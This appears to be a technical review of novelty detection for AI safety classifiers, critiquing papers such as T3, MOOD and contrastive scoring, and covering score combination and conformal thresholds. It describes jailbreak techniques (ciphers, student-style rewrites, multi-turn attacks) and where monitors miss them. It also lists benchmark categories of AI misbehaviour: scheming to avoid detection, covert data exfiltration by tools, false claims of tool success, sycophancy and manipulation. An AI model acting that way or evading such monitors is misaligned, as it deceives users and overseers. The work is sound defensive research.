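Confidence in the average prediction can't distinguish the first two cases, but disagreement can. Neither detects the third.

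Members of an ensemble are likely to make the same errors when they have the same training data and start from the same pretrained model. If five classifiers each have an independent 50% chance of missing a harmful request, all five miss it about 3% of the time, but this rises to 50% if they all rely on the same shortcut.

The earlier toy case shows how this happens. The training data there never changed *b*, the weight on the topic feature, so members that start with different random values of *b* will respond differently to a new topic. Members respond alike if they start from the same pretrained model, because they begin with the same *b*. Weight decay also makes them agree, by pulling every member's *b* towards 0.

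Feng and colleagues tried an ensemble of five safety classifiers, which did no better than a single one because its members' outputs were highly correlated. They scored each conversation by the highest "unsafe" score from any member, so they didn't directly test disagreement between members. Using different pretrained models or different training data should make the members' errors less similar, but errors caused by gaps in all the datasets would remain.

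Adding familiar training data can also make disagreement a weaker signal. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, all plausible versions of a classifier converge, so they stop disagreeing even on novel inputs. In a small image experiment that approximated these classifiers, detection got worse as the training set grew.

### A language model's stated uncertainty

An operator can also ask a language model how certain it is. Feng and colleagues gave models written rules and asked how certain they were about whether a conversation complied. That question concerns the label, so Li and colleagues' objection also applies. A model may confidently judge a conversation that is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and it can't compare the conversation with that data unless someone shows it examples.

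Stated uncertainty can also be too coarse for a strict threshold. Suppose a model gives its highest uncertainty rating to 3% of familiar safe requests. A threshold that allows only 1% false positives must then be above that rating, so it flags nothing. Ties at the top rating could be one reason stated uncertainty caught no harmful conversations with three of the six models Feng and colleagues tried at a 1% false-positive rate.

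### When these scores add something to distance

*Confidence* can catch a request that falls between two clusters. In the two-number example, a single Gaussian misses the halfway request, but the classifier's confidence is only 50% because the request lies exactly on its boundary. However, confidence misses the jargon request, which distance catches easily.

*Energy* can use the length of a representation, which a distance calculation ignores if the representations are normalised first. For example, two representations that point in the same direction, the second half as long as the first, might have logits of (8, 4) and (4, 2), giving energies of −8.02 and −4.13. Using length helps when novel requests produce weak activations, an effect Pearce and colleagues describe for images.

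*Perplexity* from a separate language model doesn't depend on what information the safety classifier kept about the request. It is most promising for requests that are strange throughout, such as text in a simple cipher, because they contain little ordinary text to lower the score.

*Disagreement* between classifiers can help when an operator cares about unfamiliar requests only if the unfamiliarity affects the verdict. The knitting pattern is far from the reference set, but the classifiers in a varied ensemble might all label it safe, which would avoid a false alarm.

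*Stated uncertainty* is worth trying when the reference is a written policy instead of a set of examples. An operator could ask whether any rule covers the request, although Feng and colleagues didn't test that question.

A second score may make the same mistakes as the first, so an operator should check that it finds requests the first one missed. Li and colleagues found that adding confidence to Mahalanobis distance improved detection of texture photographs for some image models but gave no clear advantage on two other novel datasets.

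## Fit the detector on safe requests alone or with harmful examples

Whichever score an operator chooses, fitting it on safe requests alone assumes that harmful requests look different from those safe requests and that new harmless requests look similar to them. Adding harmful examples makes both assumptions less important, but detection then depends on future harmful requests resembling those examples more than they resemble safe requests.

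A detector fitted only on everyday safe requests should flag both the knitting pattern and the café reviews, but one that also learned from examples of violence, drugs and burglary could let both through, because neither request resembles those examples.

### How Trust The Typical works

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, fitted a detector called T3 on safe prompts only. The procedure is as follows:

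1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts from public datasets of instructions to AI assistants, such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.
2. Turn each prompt into three normalised representations, using three general embedding models.
3. Split the safe prompts into two halves. One half is the reference set, and the other half stands in for incoming requests.
4. For each incoming request, compute four statistics about its nearest neighbours with each embedding model, which gives 12 numbers.
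5. Fit a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to these 12 numbers. A new request gets a high novelty score if its own 12 numbers are unusual for a safe request.

To compute the four statistics, T3 draws a ball around each prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour. A reference prompt's neighbours are other reference prompts, while an incoming request's neighbours are the other requests in the same batch.

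- *Precision* is 1 if the request falls inside the ball of at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- *Density* measures how many reference prompts have a ball that contains the request.
- *Neighbour recall* is the share of reference prompts that fall inside the request's own ball. The paper calls this "recall", but it is unrelated to the share of harmful requests that a detector catches.
- *Coverage* is 1 if the request's own ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

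Precision and density compare the request with the reference set alone. Neighbour recall and coverage also depend on the rest of the batch, which determines the size of the request's ball. Suppose a request is 0.4 from the nearest reference prompt. If its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch is 0.6 away, the ball contains that prompt and coverage is 1. If the same request is in a batch full of similar requests and its k-th nearest neighbour is only 0.2 away, the ball contains no reference prompts and coverage is 0.

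This could make T3 look better in a benchmark than in use, because a benchmark supplies many similar harmful prompts at once. Ganguly and colleagues derive a large-sample formula for coverage, assuming that the whole batch comes from one source. If the batch is as large as the reference set, the chance that a request counts as covered is about 1 − e^(−kr), where *r* is how common such requests are among safe prompts divided by how common they are in the batch.

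Suppose k = 5 and a certain kind of harmful request is 100 times as common in a harmful dataset as among safe prompts. In a batch from that dataset, *r* is 0.01 for such a request, so its chance of coverage is only about 5%. If just 1% of the batch is harmful, as might happen with real traffic, *r* rises to about 0.5 and the chance of coverage to roughly 90%, so the request would look ordinary by this measure.

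When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two statistics, FPR@95 on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%, while AUROC stayed between 0.95 and 0.97. An operator who scores requests one at a time has no batch, so the higher error rates are probably a better guide to what they would see. A fixed set of safe requests could replace the batch, but these results don't show how well that would work.

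### What T3 detects well and badly

T3's results range from nearly perfect to barely above chance. The table shows its AUROC when it uses the one-class support vector machine and harmful items are the target. The last column shows the best result among the trained safety classifiers and commercial moderation services compared.

| Benchmark | T3 | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social-media posts) | 0.994 | 0.921 |
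| AdvBench (blunt harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 0.891 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.837 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.889 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.883 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.853 |
| XSTest (short questions in plain language) | 0.580 | 0.842 |

Several trained classifiers reached about 0.8 on XSTest, so the weak result there doesn't reflect an unusually hard benchmark. The Gaussian mixture version of T3 improved somewhat on that result, scoring 0.679, but fell well short of the trained classifiers.

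T3 also did well on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that AI systems tend to refuse. T3's AUROC was 0.934, about the same as the 0.931 of DuoGuard, a small trained classifier. But for this test, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result suggests that operators can reduce known false alarms by adding similar requests to the reference set. It doesn't show that a detector fitted on ordinary instructions would avoid those false alarms.

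The paper's claim that T3 cuts false positives by a factor of 10 to 40 is harder to assess, partly because Ganguly and colleagues converted Llama Guard's verdicts into a few fixed scores. Such coarse scores produce ties, which can distort FPR@95. On OffensEval, Llama Guard's FPR@95 was 100% with the fixed scores and 70% with the classifier's probabilities, compared with 2% for T3.

The figures may also measure something other than false positives. The paper defines FPR@95 in the usual way, with harmful prompts as the target. But on OR-Bench, the Gaussian mixture version's figure is 22.17%, which equals 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but doesn't match any whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. It is probably the share of harmful prompts that passed when the threshold was set to accept 95% of safe ones. That would still be useful, but a low value would mean few missed harmful prompts instead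 of few false alarms.

### Whether harmful requests have to be unusual

Ganguly and colleagues argue that attackers must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for attacks that add a string of odd characters or hide a request in a cipher. They also make the good practical point that a defender can't list every future attack but can collect examples of safe use.

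But many harmful requests don't need a trick. "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she's away?" uses the same everyday words as a harmless question about being locked out. If such requests lie among the safe ones, a detector fitted on safe requests should do badly on them. T3's results on XSTest and BeaverTails fit this explanation.

The paper's appendix contains more direct evidence against the premise. Ganguly and colleagues also tried plain Mahalanobis distance, which got an AUROC of 0.272 on AdvBench and 0.229 on XSTest. Both are far below 0.5, so the harmful prompts were usually closer to the centre of the safe prompts than held-out safe prompts were.

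T3 can in principle use this pattern, because it flags any unusual combination of statistics, including one caused by a request being too close to the centre. The batch could also explain why T3 detected AdvBench so well, since a set of similar instructions gives each prompt a small ball that contains few reference prompts.

A difference in genre could explain the best results more simply. T3's safe examples are mostly instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval and several other benchmarks consist of social-media posts. The two differ in grammar, spelling and purpose, so a detector could separate them without using information about harm. Testing T3 on harmless posts from the same platforms would show whether it responds to offensiveness or genre.

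A similar problem affects T3's AUROC of 0.888 on WildGuardMix. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or written in an adversarial style, so flagging a harmless prompt in that style improved the result.

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on attacks designed to look ordinary. The attacks came from HILL, which rewrites harmful instructions as a student's questions, like "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". T3 detected them with an AUROC of 0.98 after fitting on 1,250 prompts from Dolly. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the harmful intent leaves unusual patterns in the wording. However, the test used only 46 attacks, all produced by HILL, and T3 may have recognised their shared style. Testing T3 on harmless questions in the same style would help to distinguish these explanations.

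They also found that safe-only fitting failed completely when they treated the preferred answers in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset as safe and the rejected answers as harmful. Every method scored close to 0.5. They blame the reference data, because the preferred answers contain profanity and often differ from the rejected ones by only a few words. They conclude that the safe examples need careful selection and that a reasoning model should judge requests near the boundary. The appendix lists hh-rlhf among the sources of T3's own safe prompts, which shows how easily unsuitable examples can enter a reference set.

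### Two results for Mahalanobis distance

One figure in the paper seems to contradict the appendix. It shows Mahalanobis distance separating 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944. In the appendix, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance is only 0.62 to 0.73 on six sets of toxic text, and 0.22 to 0.54 on six sets of harmful requests and attacks. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

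The figure could be too high if the mean and covariance were estimated from the same 10,000 safe texts used to test the detector, because texts used for fitting get smaller distances than new ones. For Gaussian data with 1,024 dimensions, this difference alone would separate new safe texts from the fitted ones with an AUROC of about 0.96, so the detector would appear to work well even if the "toxic" texts were harmless.

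The choice of safe texts is another possible cause. A neighbouring figure uses only Alpaca, while the tables use a mixture of datasets. A single dataset covers a narrower range of text, so other text is more likely to fall outside that range. Either way, the appendix results are the better guide because they come from held-out safe prompts.

Some of the other baselines were at a disadvantage. For relative Mahalanobis distance, Ganguly and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to all the safe data and another to a random part of it. Both Gaussians estimate the same distribution, so subtracting one distance from the other leaves mostly noise. Nearest neighbours needed no such adaptation and scored 0.77 to 0.84 on toxic text, but at most 0.67 on the harmful requests and attacks.

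### When harmless requests are new

The second assumption behind safe-only fitting, that new harmless requests resemble old ones, also fails in practice. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests this assumption with JailDAM, which detects attacks on models that read both images and text and learns only from harmless inputs. JailDAM's AUROC was 0.913 on its original test, where the harmless inputs came from the same dataset as the training examples.

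Adding harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources, such as questions about medical scans, reduced JailDAM's AUROC to 0.706. The detector still caught about 95% of the attacks, but its precision, the share of flagged inputs that were attacks, fell from 95% to 57%. Harmful examples might help a detector tell unfamiliar attacks from unfamiliar harmless inputs, and researchers have tried several ways of using them.

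### Train with real or invented outliers

Outlier exposure adds examples to the training data that stand in for novel requests. The classifier learns the usual labels for familiar requests and learns to be uncertain about the stand-ins. With two labels, a common penalty on each stand-in is

−½ log p(unsafe) − ½ log p(safe)

The penalty is 0.69 when the classifier gives each label 50%, and 2.31 when it gives one label 99%. Training to reduce this penalty lowers the classifier's confidence on the stand-ins, which makes low confidence a better sign of novelty. Other versions raise the energy of the stand-ins or give them a separate label.

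The main difficulty is finding stand-in examples that represent what users will send. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, had a language model generate them. To get novel examples close to the familiar data, they showed the model familiar examples and asked for different ones. To get more distant examples, they had the model write a few seed examples and then use those as a guide. After removing repetitive and low-quality text, they trained a classifier to label text as acceptable, harmful or novel.

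In one set of tests, the familiar data consisted of safe exchanges and exchanges about non-violent unethical behaviour. The table gives AUROC for detecting four kinds of novel text. The last column gives the results for a classifier trained on real examples from the novel source, which is outlier exposure under ideal conditions.

| Novel text | Low confidence, no outliers | Invented outliers | Real outliers |
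|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0.817 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Python programming problems | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 0.720 | 0.846 | 0.945 |
| Discrimination and hate speech | 0.536 | 0.744 | 0.864 |

Invented outliers helped in every case, but the new categories of harm remained hard to detect. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar text, 66% of the discrimination and hate speech passed as familiar. Even with real outliers from those categories, 51% passed.

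Adding the third label also reduced accuracy on the familiar data, from 83.5% to 68.9% in the test on sexual content, drugs and weapons. An operator can avoid this by leaving the original classifier unchanged and training a separate model to detect novelty. Abbas and colleagues found that the separate model worked about as well as the three-label version.

Neither kind of outlier exposure can show that a detector finds harms nobody anticipated. Abbas and colleagues generated separate outliers to imitate each novel dataset, so they had already decided what kind of novelty to expect. There was some transfer between kinds, as a detector trained with imitations of hateful statements and maths problems also flagged every Python problem at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar text. But Python problems are similar to maths problems, and an unknown harm may be less similar to any invented example.

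### Compare distances to safe and harmful examples

Contrastive scoring measures how much closer a request is to known harmful examples than to safe ones. A harmless request on a new topic may be far from both, so the difference between the two distances needn't be large. *Representational Contrastive Scoring* (RCS), the method proposed in the paper that tested JailDAM, applies this idea to the hidden layers of the model it protects:

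1. Choose a layer that separates harmful prompts from nearly identical harmless ones.
2. Take the activations at the last token, before the model starts to answer.
3. Train a small network to reduce these activations, typically about 4,000 numbers, to 256. The training keeps examples from the same dataset together and pushes the centres of the safe and harmful examples apart.
4. Measure the distance to the nearest safe cluster and subtract the distance to the nearest harmful cluster. A higher score suggests harm.

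One version uses Mahalanobis distance, and another uses the distance to the 50th-nearest example of each kind. The Mahalanobis version reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the model LLaVA, in a test that included a family of attacks absent from training. The detector caught 97% of attacks but flagged 15% of harmless inputs, which would be too many for most products. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many attacks the detector would then catch.

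A separate comparison suggests that the contrast with harmful examples itself helps, even without access to the protected model's hidden layers. JailDAM's AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915 when researchers added a second component that learned from harmful inputs and used the difference between the two components as the score.

The drawback is that the subtraction can hide the novelty that a safe-only detector would find. The earlier two-number example shows this, with distances in standard deviations:

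| Request | Distance to safe centre | Distance to harmful centre | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safe request | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| Average harmful request | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Jargon request at (1.5, 6.5) | 10 | 15.6 | −5.6 |

The jargon request is 10 standard deviations from any safe request but even further from known harmful ones, so the detector lets it through at a threshold of 0. If the request is a new kind of harm, adding the harmful examples has made the detector miss a request it would have caught if fitted on safe requests alone.

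The paper describes its score as an approximation of log(p(x | harmful) / p(x | safe)), which compares two known sources. This makes contrastive scoring closer to a second safety classifier than to a novelty detector. Results on the held-out attack family show that it can generalise to related attacks, but not that it can generalise to harms unlike both the safe and harmful examples.

The researchers found such a failure with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, in which each request looks harmless. Both versions failed to detect these attacks until the training data included examples of them. Adding 5 to 10 examples greatly improved detection, so contrastive scoring may be a good way to respond quickly to newly discovered attacks.

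*Class prototypes* are a simpler form of the same idea. A prototype is the average representation of a class, so the operator needs only one for safe requests and one for harmful requests. A new request gets the label of the nearest prototype, and adding a category of harm only requires computing another average. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* reports that a lightweight classifier can robustly recognise unsafe prompts from the final hidden state of the last token alone, which supports building simple detectors of this sort on a language model's own activations.

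Prototypes can lose even more information about novelty. If both classes share a covariance matrix and the score subtracts squared Mahalanobis distances, the score depends only on the direction that best separates the two classes. The jargon request scores 10² − (12² + 10²) = −144, and the average safe request scores the same, 0 − 12² = −144. The unfamiliar jargon adds 10² to both squared distances, so it cancels out, as it did with relative Mahalanobis distance.

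### Use harmful examples only for tuning

An operator can also fit the detector on acceptable examples and use harmful ones only to choose its settings. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this for company policies, such as an airline's rules on refunds. Its detector reads the model's response as well as the user's request, so it can catch a forbidden answer to an innocent question, but only after the model has written the answer.

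The researchers had GPT-4o write compliant and violating examples for each policy category. They ran these examples through an open language model and recorded its activations at the last token. Using only the compliant examples, they found the 15 main directions of variation and rescaled each to have the same variance, a step called whitening. The score is the distance from the centre after whitening, which is Mahalanobis distance restricted to those 15 directions. They then used a small set of compliant and violating examples to choose the layer and threshold.

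On DynaBench, a benchmark of policy violations, the detector reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 86.0%. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained specifically for such policies, scored 73.1%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1% when the researchers gave it the rules and asked for a verdict. The detector's score depended heavily on which model supplied the activations, and fell to 66.8% with Mistral-7B.

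With activations from Qwen3-8B, the whitening detector scored 78.4%. A linear classifier given the same small set of examples, including the violations, scored 63.8% when trained on all categories together and 44.7% when trained on each separately. Rachmil and colleagues think there were too few violations for the linear classifier to learn a reliable boundary. These results suggest that a few harmful examples may be more useful for tuning a detector than for fitting one.

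The method still hasn't been shown to work without examples of harm, because violations influenced the choice of both the layer and the threshold. The threshold transferred poorly to real records of AI agents, in a test with 25 violations and 25 compliant cases. AUROC was 0.87, but F1 was lower than GPT-4o-mini's until the researchers chose a new threshold. In the five most common DynaBench categories, the detector wrongly flagged between 14% and 17% of compliant conversations.

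### Which strategy to choose

The choice depends mainly on how the operator wants to handle harmless requests unlike the reference set. If the operator is willing to block or review them, fitting on safe requests alone makes sense. This suits a product with a narrow purpose, such as a maths tutor, which can reasonably decline to discuss cooking. Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly all methods could distinguish maths problems from unrelated topics such as cooking.

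If harmless requests on new topics have to get through, as in a general chatbot, the detector needs information about harm as well as novelty. The number of harmful examples then matters:

- With a few dozen, fit on safe requests and use the harmful examples to choose the layer and threshold.
- With hundreds or more, spread over several categories, contrastive scoring is worth trying. RCS used about 2,000 training examples in total, and its false-positive rate still varied by several percentage points between runs.
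- With no examples of a harm that the operator expects, invented outliers are a reasonable substitute.

An operator who adds harmful examples should still record a request's distance from all known examples as a separate score, because a score that contrasts safe and harmful examples can hide that distance. The operator should also keep at least one category of harm out of fitting and tuning. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the detector recognises new harms or only those used to fit and tune it.

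## Combine the novelty score with the classifier and set a threshold

Once an operator has fitted a detector, every request has two scores, one for harm and one for novelty. The system must make one decision per request, so the operator needs a rule that combines the scores and a threshold for the result.

### Three ways to combine the scores

One rule flags a request if either the novelty score or the classifier score is high. Another adds the scores and flags the request if the total is high. The table shows both rules applied to invented scores, scaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among familiar safe requests. If the scores are independent and normally distributed among those requests, each rule flags about 1% of them.

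| Request | Harm score | Novelty score | Either above 2.58 | Sum above 3.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the neighbour's flat | 6 | 0 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Fake café reviews | 0 | 5 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Knitting pattern | 0 | 6 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Getting into the neighbour's email | 2 | 2 | Passed | Flagged |
| Opening a locked door without the key | 3 | −1 | Flagged | Passed |

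The sum catches the email request, which is only somewhat suspicious and somewhat unfamiliar. But it lets the door request through, because very familiar wording offsets a high harm score. An operator who wants to prevent this can use the first rule, or keep a separate threshold for the classifier alongside the sum.

Flagging a request when either score crosses its threshold requires stricter thresholds than using one score alone. If each score flags 1% of familiar safe requests, the two together flag 1.99% when they are independent and 2% when they never flag the same request. Setting each threshold to flag 0.5% of these requests keeps the total at or below 1%, however the scores are related. Leong (2026) gives this correction (Bonferroni) in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, along with a slightly looser one (Šidák) for independent detectors.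 To keep the total at α, Šidák allows each of k detectors a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). With two detectors and a total of 1%, that is 0.501% each, almost the same as Bonferroni's 0.5%.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives some theoretical support for combining the scores. It derives the best rule for a classifier that can decline to answer, based on the classifier's confidence and how much more likely the input is under the familiar distribution than under the novel one. A less familiar request should therefore need higher confidence to pass. Adding the two scores approximates this rule better than setting a separate threshold for each. But we can't derive the weights for the sum from the theory, because nobody knows the novel distribution in advance.

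The third option is a cascade, in which a check that takes little compute screens every request and a slower, more accurate one examines those the first selects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's cascades for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the second. It could raise that many false alarms because escalating a conversation doesn't block it. The full cascade in a later version flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

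Both stages in those systems look for harm, and the first stage does not escalate requests that it misclassifies with high confidence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which a prompted language model judges only the requests that score between them. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows how such a design can fail. On deliberately obfuscated text, the first classifier was confident about most of its errors, so escalating inputs within 0.05 of its decision boundary sent only 6% to the second stage. Widening the margin to 0.35 raised the share to 55% and F1 by 33 points, but required many more calls to the second stage.

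A high novelty score can be a second reason to escalate a request. If the classifier gives the café request a 1% probability of harm, the request falls outside any reasonable margin around 50%, but it could still go to the second stage because of its novelty score.

### How MOOD weights the scores

For their MOOD benchmark, Feng and colleagues used a weighted sum:

combined score = classifier score + λ × novelty score

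The weight λ matters because the raw scores have different scales. Their Mahalanobis distances typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the classifier's logits were much smaller, so an unweighted sum would mostly measure novelty. They chose λ as follows:

1. For each candidate λ, set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations score above it.
2. Measure recall on familiar unsafe conversations at that threshold.
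3. Keep the largest λ that doesn't lower this recall.

Suppose recall is 90% with λ = 0, 91% with 0.02, 90% with 0.05 and 84% with 0.1. The rule gives λ = 0.05. Recall falls at larger weights because safe conversations with unusual wording rise to the top of the ranking and raise the threshold. Harmful conversations with ordinary wording then fall below it.

The rule never uses novel data, which is essential for a fair test. If the operator tuned λ on jailbreaks, good results on jailbreaks would be weak evidence that the method detects harms nobody had collected examples of. Feng and colleagues may have broken this principle when they chose which activations to use, because the comparison they cite for that choice used the novel test sets.

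The rule also sets no limit on how many harmless but unfamiliar requests the system flags. Familiar conversations contain no such requests, so λ can grow until the system flags every harmless request in a new language.

### What MOOD tests

Commercial classifiers are trained on such large datasets that it is hard to find a harm that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on a restricted dataset of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, had a language model write responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and labelled the results with a second model. They tested the classifiers on seven kinds of harmful conversation excluded from training.

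In four of the test sets, the prompts are unlike those in training:

- *Jailbreaks*: the user disguises a harmful request, for example with a simple cipher.
- *Missing tools*: the AI claims that it used a software tool successfully, although the tool failed or doesn't exist.
- *Hidden tool use*: the AI does something with a tool and conceals it, such as emailing the user's data to a third party.
- *Insecure code*: the AI answers a programming request with code that contains a security hole.

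In the other three, the prompts come from the same source as the training data, and only the responses are new:

- *Scheming*: the AI's written reasoning includes a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection.
- *Extreme sycophancy*: the AI flatters the user excessively.
- *Controlling*: the AI subtly steers the user towards actions that harm them.

The jailbreak set is the most relevant to a filter that reads only requests. In the insecure code set, for example, the user asks for ordinary programming help and only the answer is harmful.

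To check that the test sets were novel, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each set's defining feature. It usually found matches in 3% or less of the classifier's training conversations. The exception was the controlling set, at 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to errors by the language model, but the classifier also did best on the controlling set.

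### What the novelty scores add

The table gives recall for the classifier based on Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Classifier | With Mahalanobis distance | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
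| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven novel sets | 31.3% | 38.1% | 36.3% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages: 38.8% for the classifier alone, 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 45.7% with both scores. The individual results show that these averages, and the ones for different activations, include the familiar unsafe set. Leaving that set out lowers every figure but slightly increases the gain from adding both scores, from 6.9 to 7.9 points.

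The gain on jailbreaks is large, with no loss on familiar harms. But every combination detects less than a tenth of the conversations in each of the two tool sets and the insecure code set. Adding perplexity to Mahalanobis distance lowers recall on all three, probably because perplexity is a weak signal there but still gets part of the weight in the combined score.

On this benchmark, adding the novelty scores raises the average about as much as loosening the classifier's threshold to permit twice as many false positives. When Feng and colleagues let the classifier alone flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average (including the familiar unsafe set) rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. The full combination averaged 45.7% at 1%.

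The value of novelty scores also depends on how strict the threshold is. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the best combination added only 2.3 points to the classifier's average, while at 2%, Mahalanobis distance added 12.2. The appendix with these figures lists 43.1% for Mahalanobis distance at 1%, but the main results list 44.8%, and the discrepancy is unexplained. Differences of a point or two between combinations therefore mean little.

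The ensemble of five classifiers averaged 29.5% on the novel sets, slightly worse than the single classifier. The five classifiers gave highly correlated scores. Taking the highest of the five also raises the scores of familiar safe conversations, which raises the threshold.

### Larger models and more varied training data

An operator could instead spend the effort on a larger classifier or better training data. Feng and colleagues tested six base models. These are the averages over the seven novel sets:

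| Base model | Classifier | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

The smallest Qwen model with novelty scores slightly outperformed a classifier about 20 times its size that didn't use them. But it isn't a full substitute for the larger classifier, because it caught 84.2% of familiar unsafe conversations, compared with 88.6% for the larger one.

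The scores also improved steadily with model size in the Qwen family, but not in the Gemma family, where the combination did worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size. The weighting rule may also have contributed. It rejects any λ that lowers recall on the 784 familiar unsafe conversations, so missing just one that the classifier had caught can force a much smaller λ. Adding the two scores to the 27B model left recall on that set at 92.6% and barely changed recall on the novel sets, as a very small λ would.

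To test the effect of varied training data, Feng and colleagues added some of the novel sets to the classifier's training. Simply adding them all and testing on the one left out would be hard to interpret, because some sets resemble each other. The two tool sets are an obvious example. They therefore compared two arrangements for each test set. In the first, six classifiers each learned from one of the other sets, and a conversation counted as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the second, one classifier learned from all six sets together. Both arrangements benefit from similar sets, so an advantage for the second would suggest that variety itself helps. With Gemma 2 9B, recall was:

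| Test set | Original training | Any of six classifiers | One classifier trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference to most other sets. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on variety alone. However, the comparison favours the six classifiers over the single one, because each has its own 1% false-positive rate and together they may flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations.

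The last column averages 51.8%, well above the 39.2% that the novelty scores achieved without new training data. An operator who can collect examples of several new kinds of harm should probably train on them first. Novelty scores are for the kinds of harm that this training doesn't cover. Feng and colleagues didn't measure how much the scores add to a classifier with the broader training.

### The cost in false alarms

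Feng and colleagues used their 500 harmless Swahili conversations to measure benign novelty. The thresholds are unchanged, so each combination still flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Combination | Recall, seven novel sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
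| With both distance and perplexity | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Perplexity provides most of the gain in recall with about a ninth of the false alarms on Swahili, so a product with users in many languages might reasonably use it as the only novelty score.

Feng and colleagues also found that adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit Mahalanobis distance reduced the share of Swahili flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, without changing average recall.

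Twenty examples can have this effect because the distance is measured relative to the variation in each direction, and English conversations hardly vary in the direction that separates them from Swahili ones. Suppose that their standard deviation in that direction is 0.01 and that Swahili conversations lie 1 unit away, or 100 standard deviations. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to a reference set of 50,000 increases the variance from 0.0001 to about 0.0005. The standard deviation rises to about 0.022, so the distance of a Swahili conversation falls from 100 to about 45.

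The same arithmetic also makes harmful requests in Swahili less conspicuous. The operator then depends on an English-trained classifier to recognise them, and Feng and colleagues tested only harmless requests.

### Set the threshold with conformal p-values

A threshold that flags 1% of one sample of safe requests may flag more of the next sample. A conformal p-value states what the threshold guarantees. The operator first fits the detector, chooses λ and makes no further changes to either. The next step is to score n familiar safe requests that played no part in the fitting. For a new request, the p-value is

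p = (1 + number of these calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose 4 of 999 calibration scores are at or above a new request's score. The request's p-value is then (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. An operator who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% flags every request with a p-value of 0.01 or less, including this one.

If the new request is familiar and safe, its score is another draw from the same distribution as the 999 calibration scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Ties can only make false positives rarer. This guarantee doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed or depend on how the detector works.

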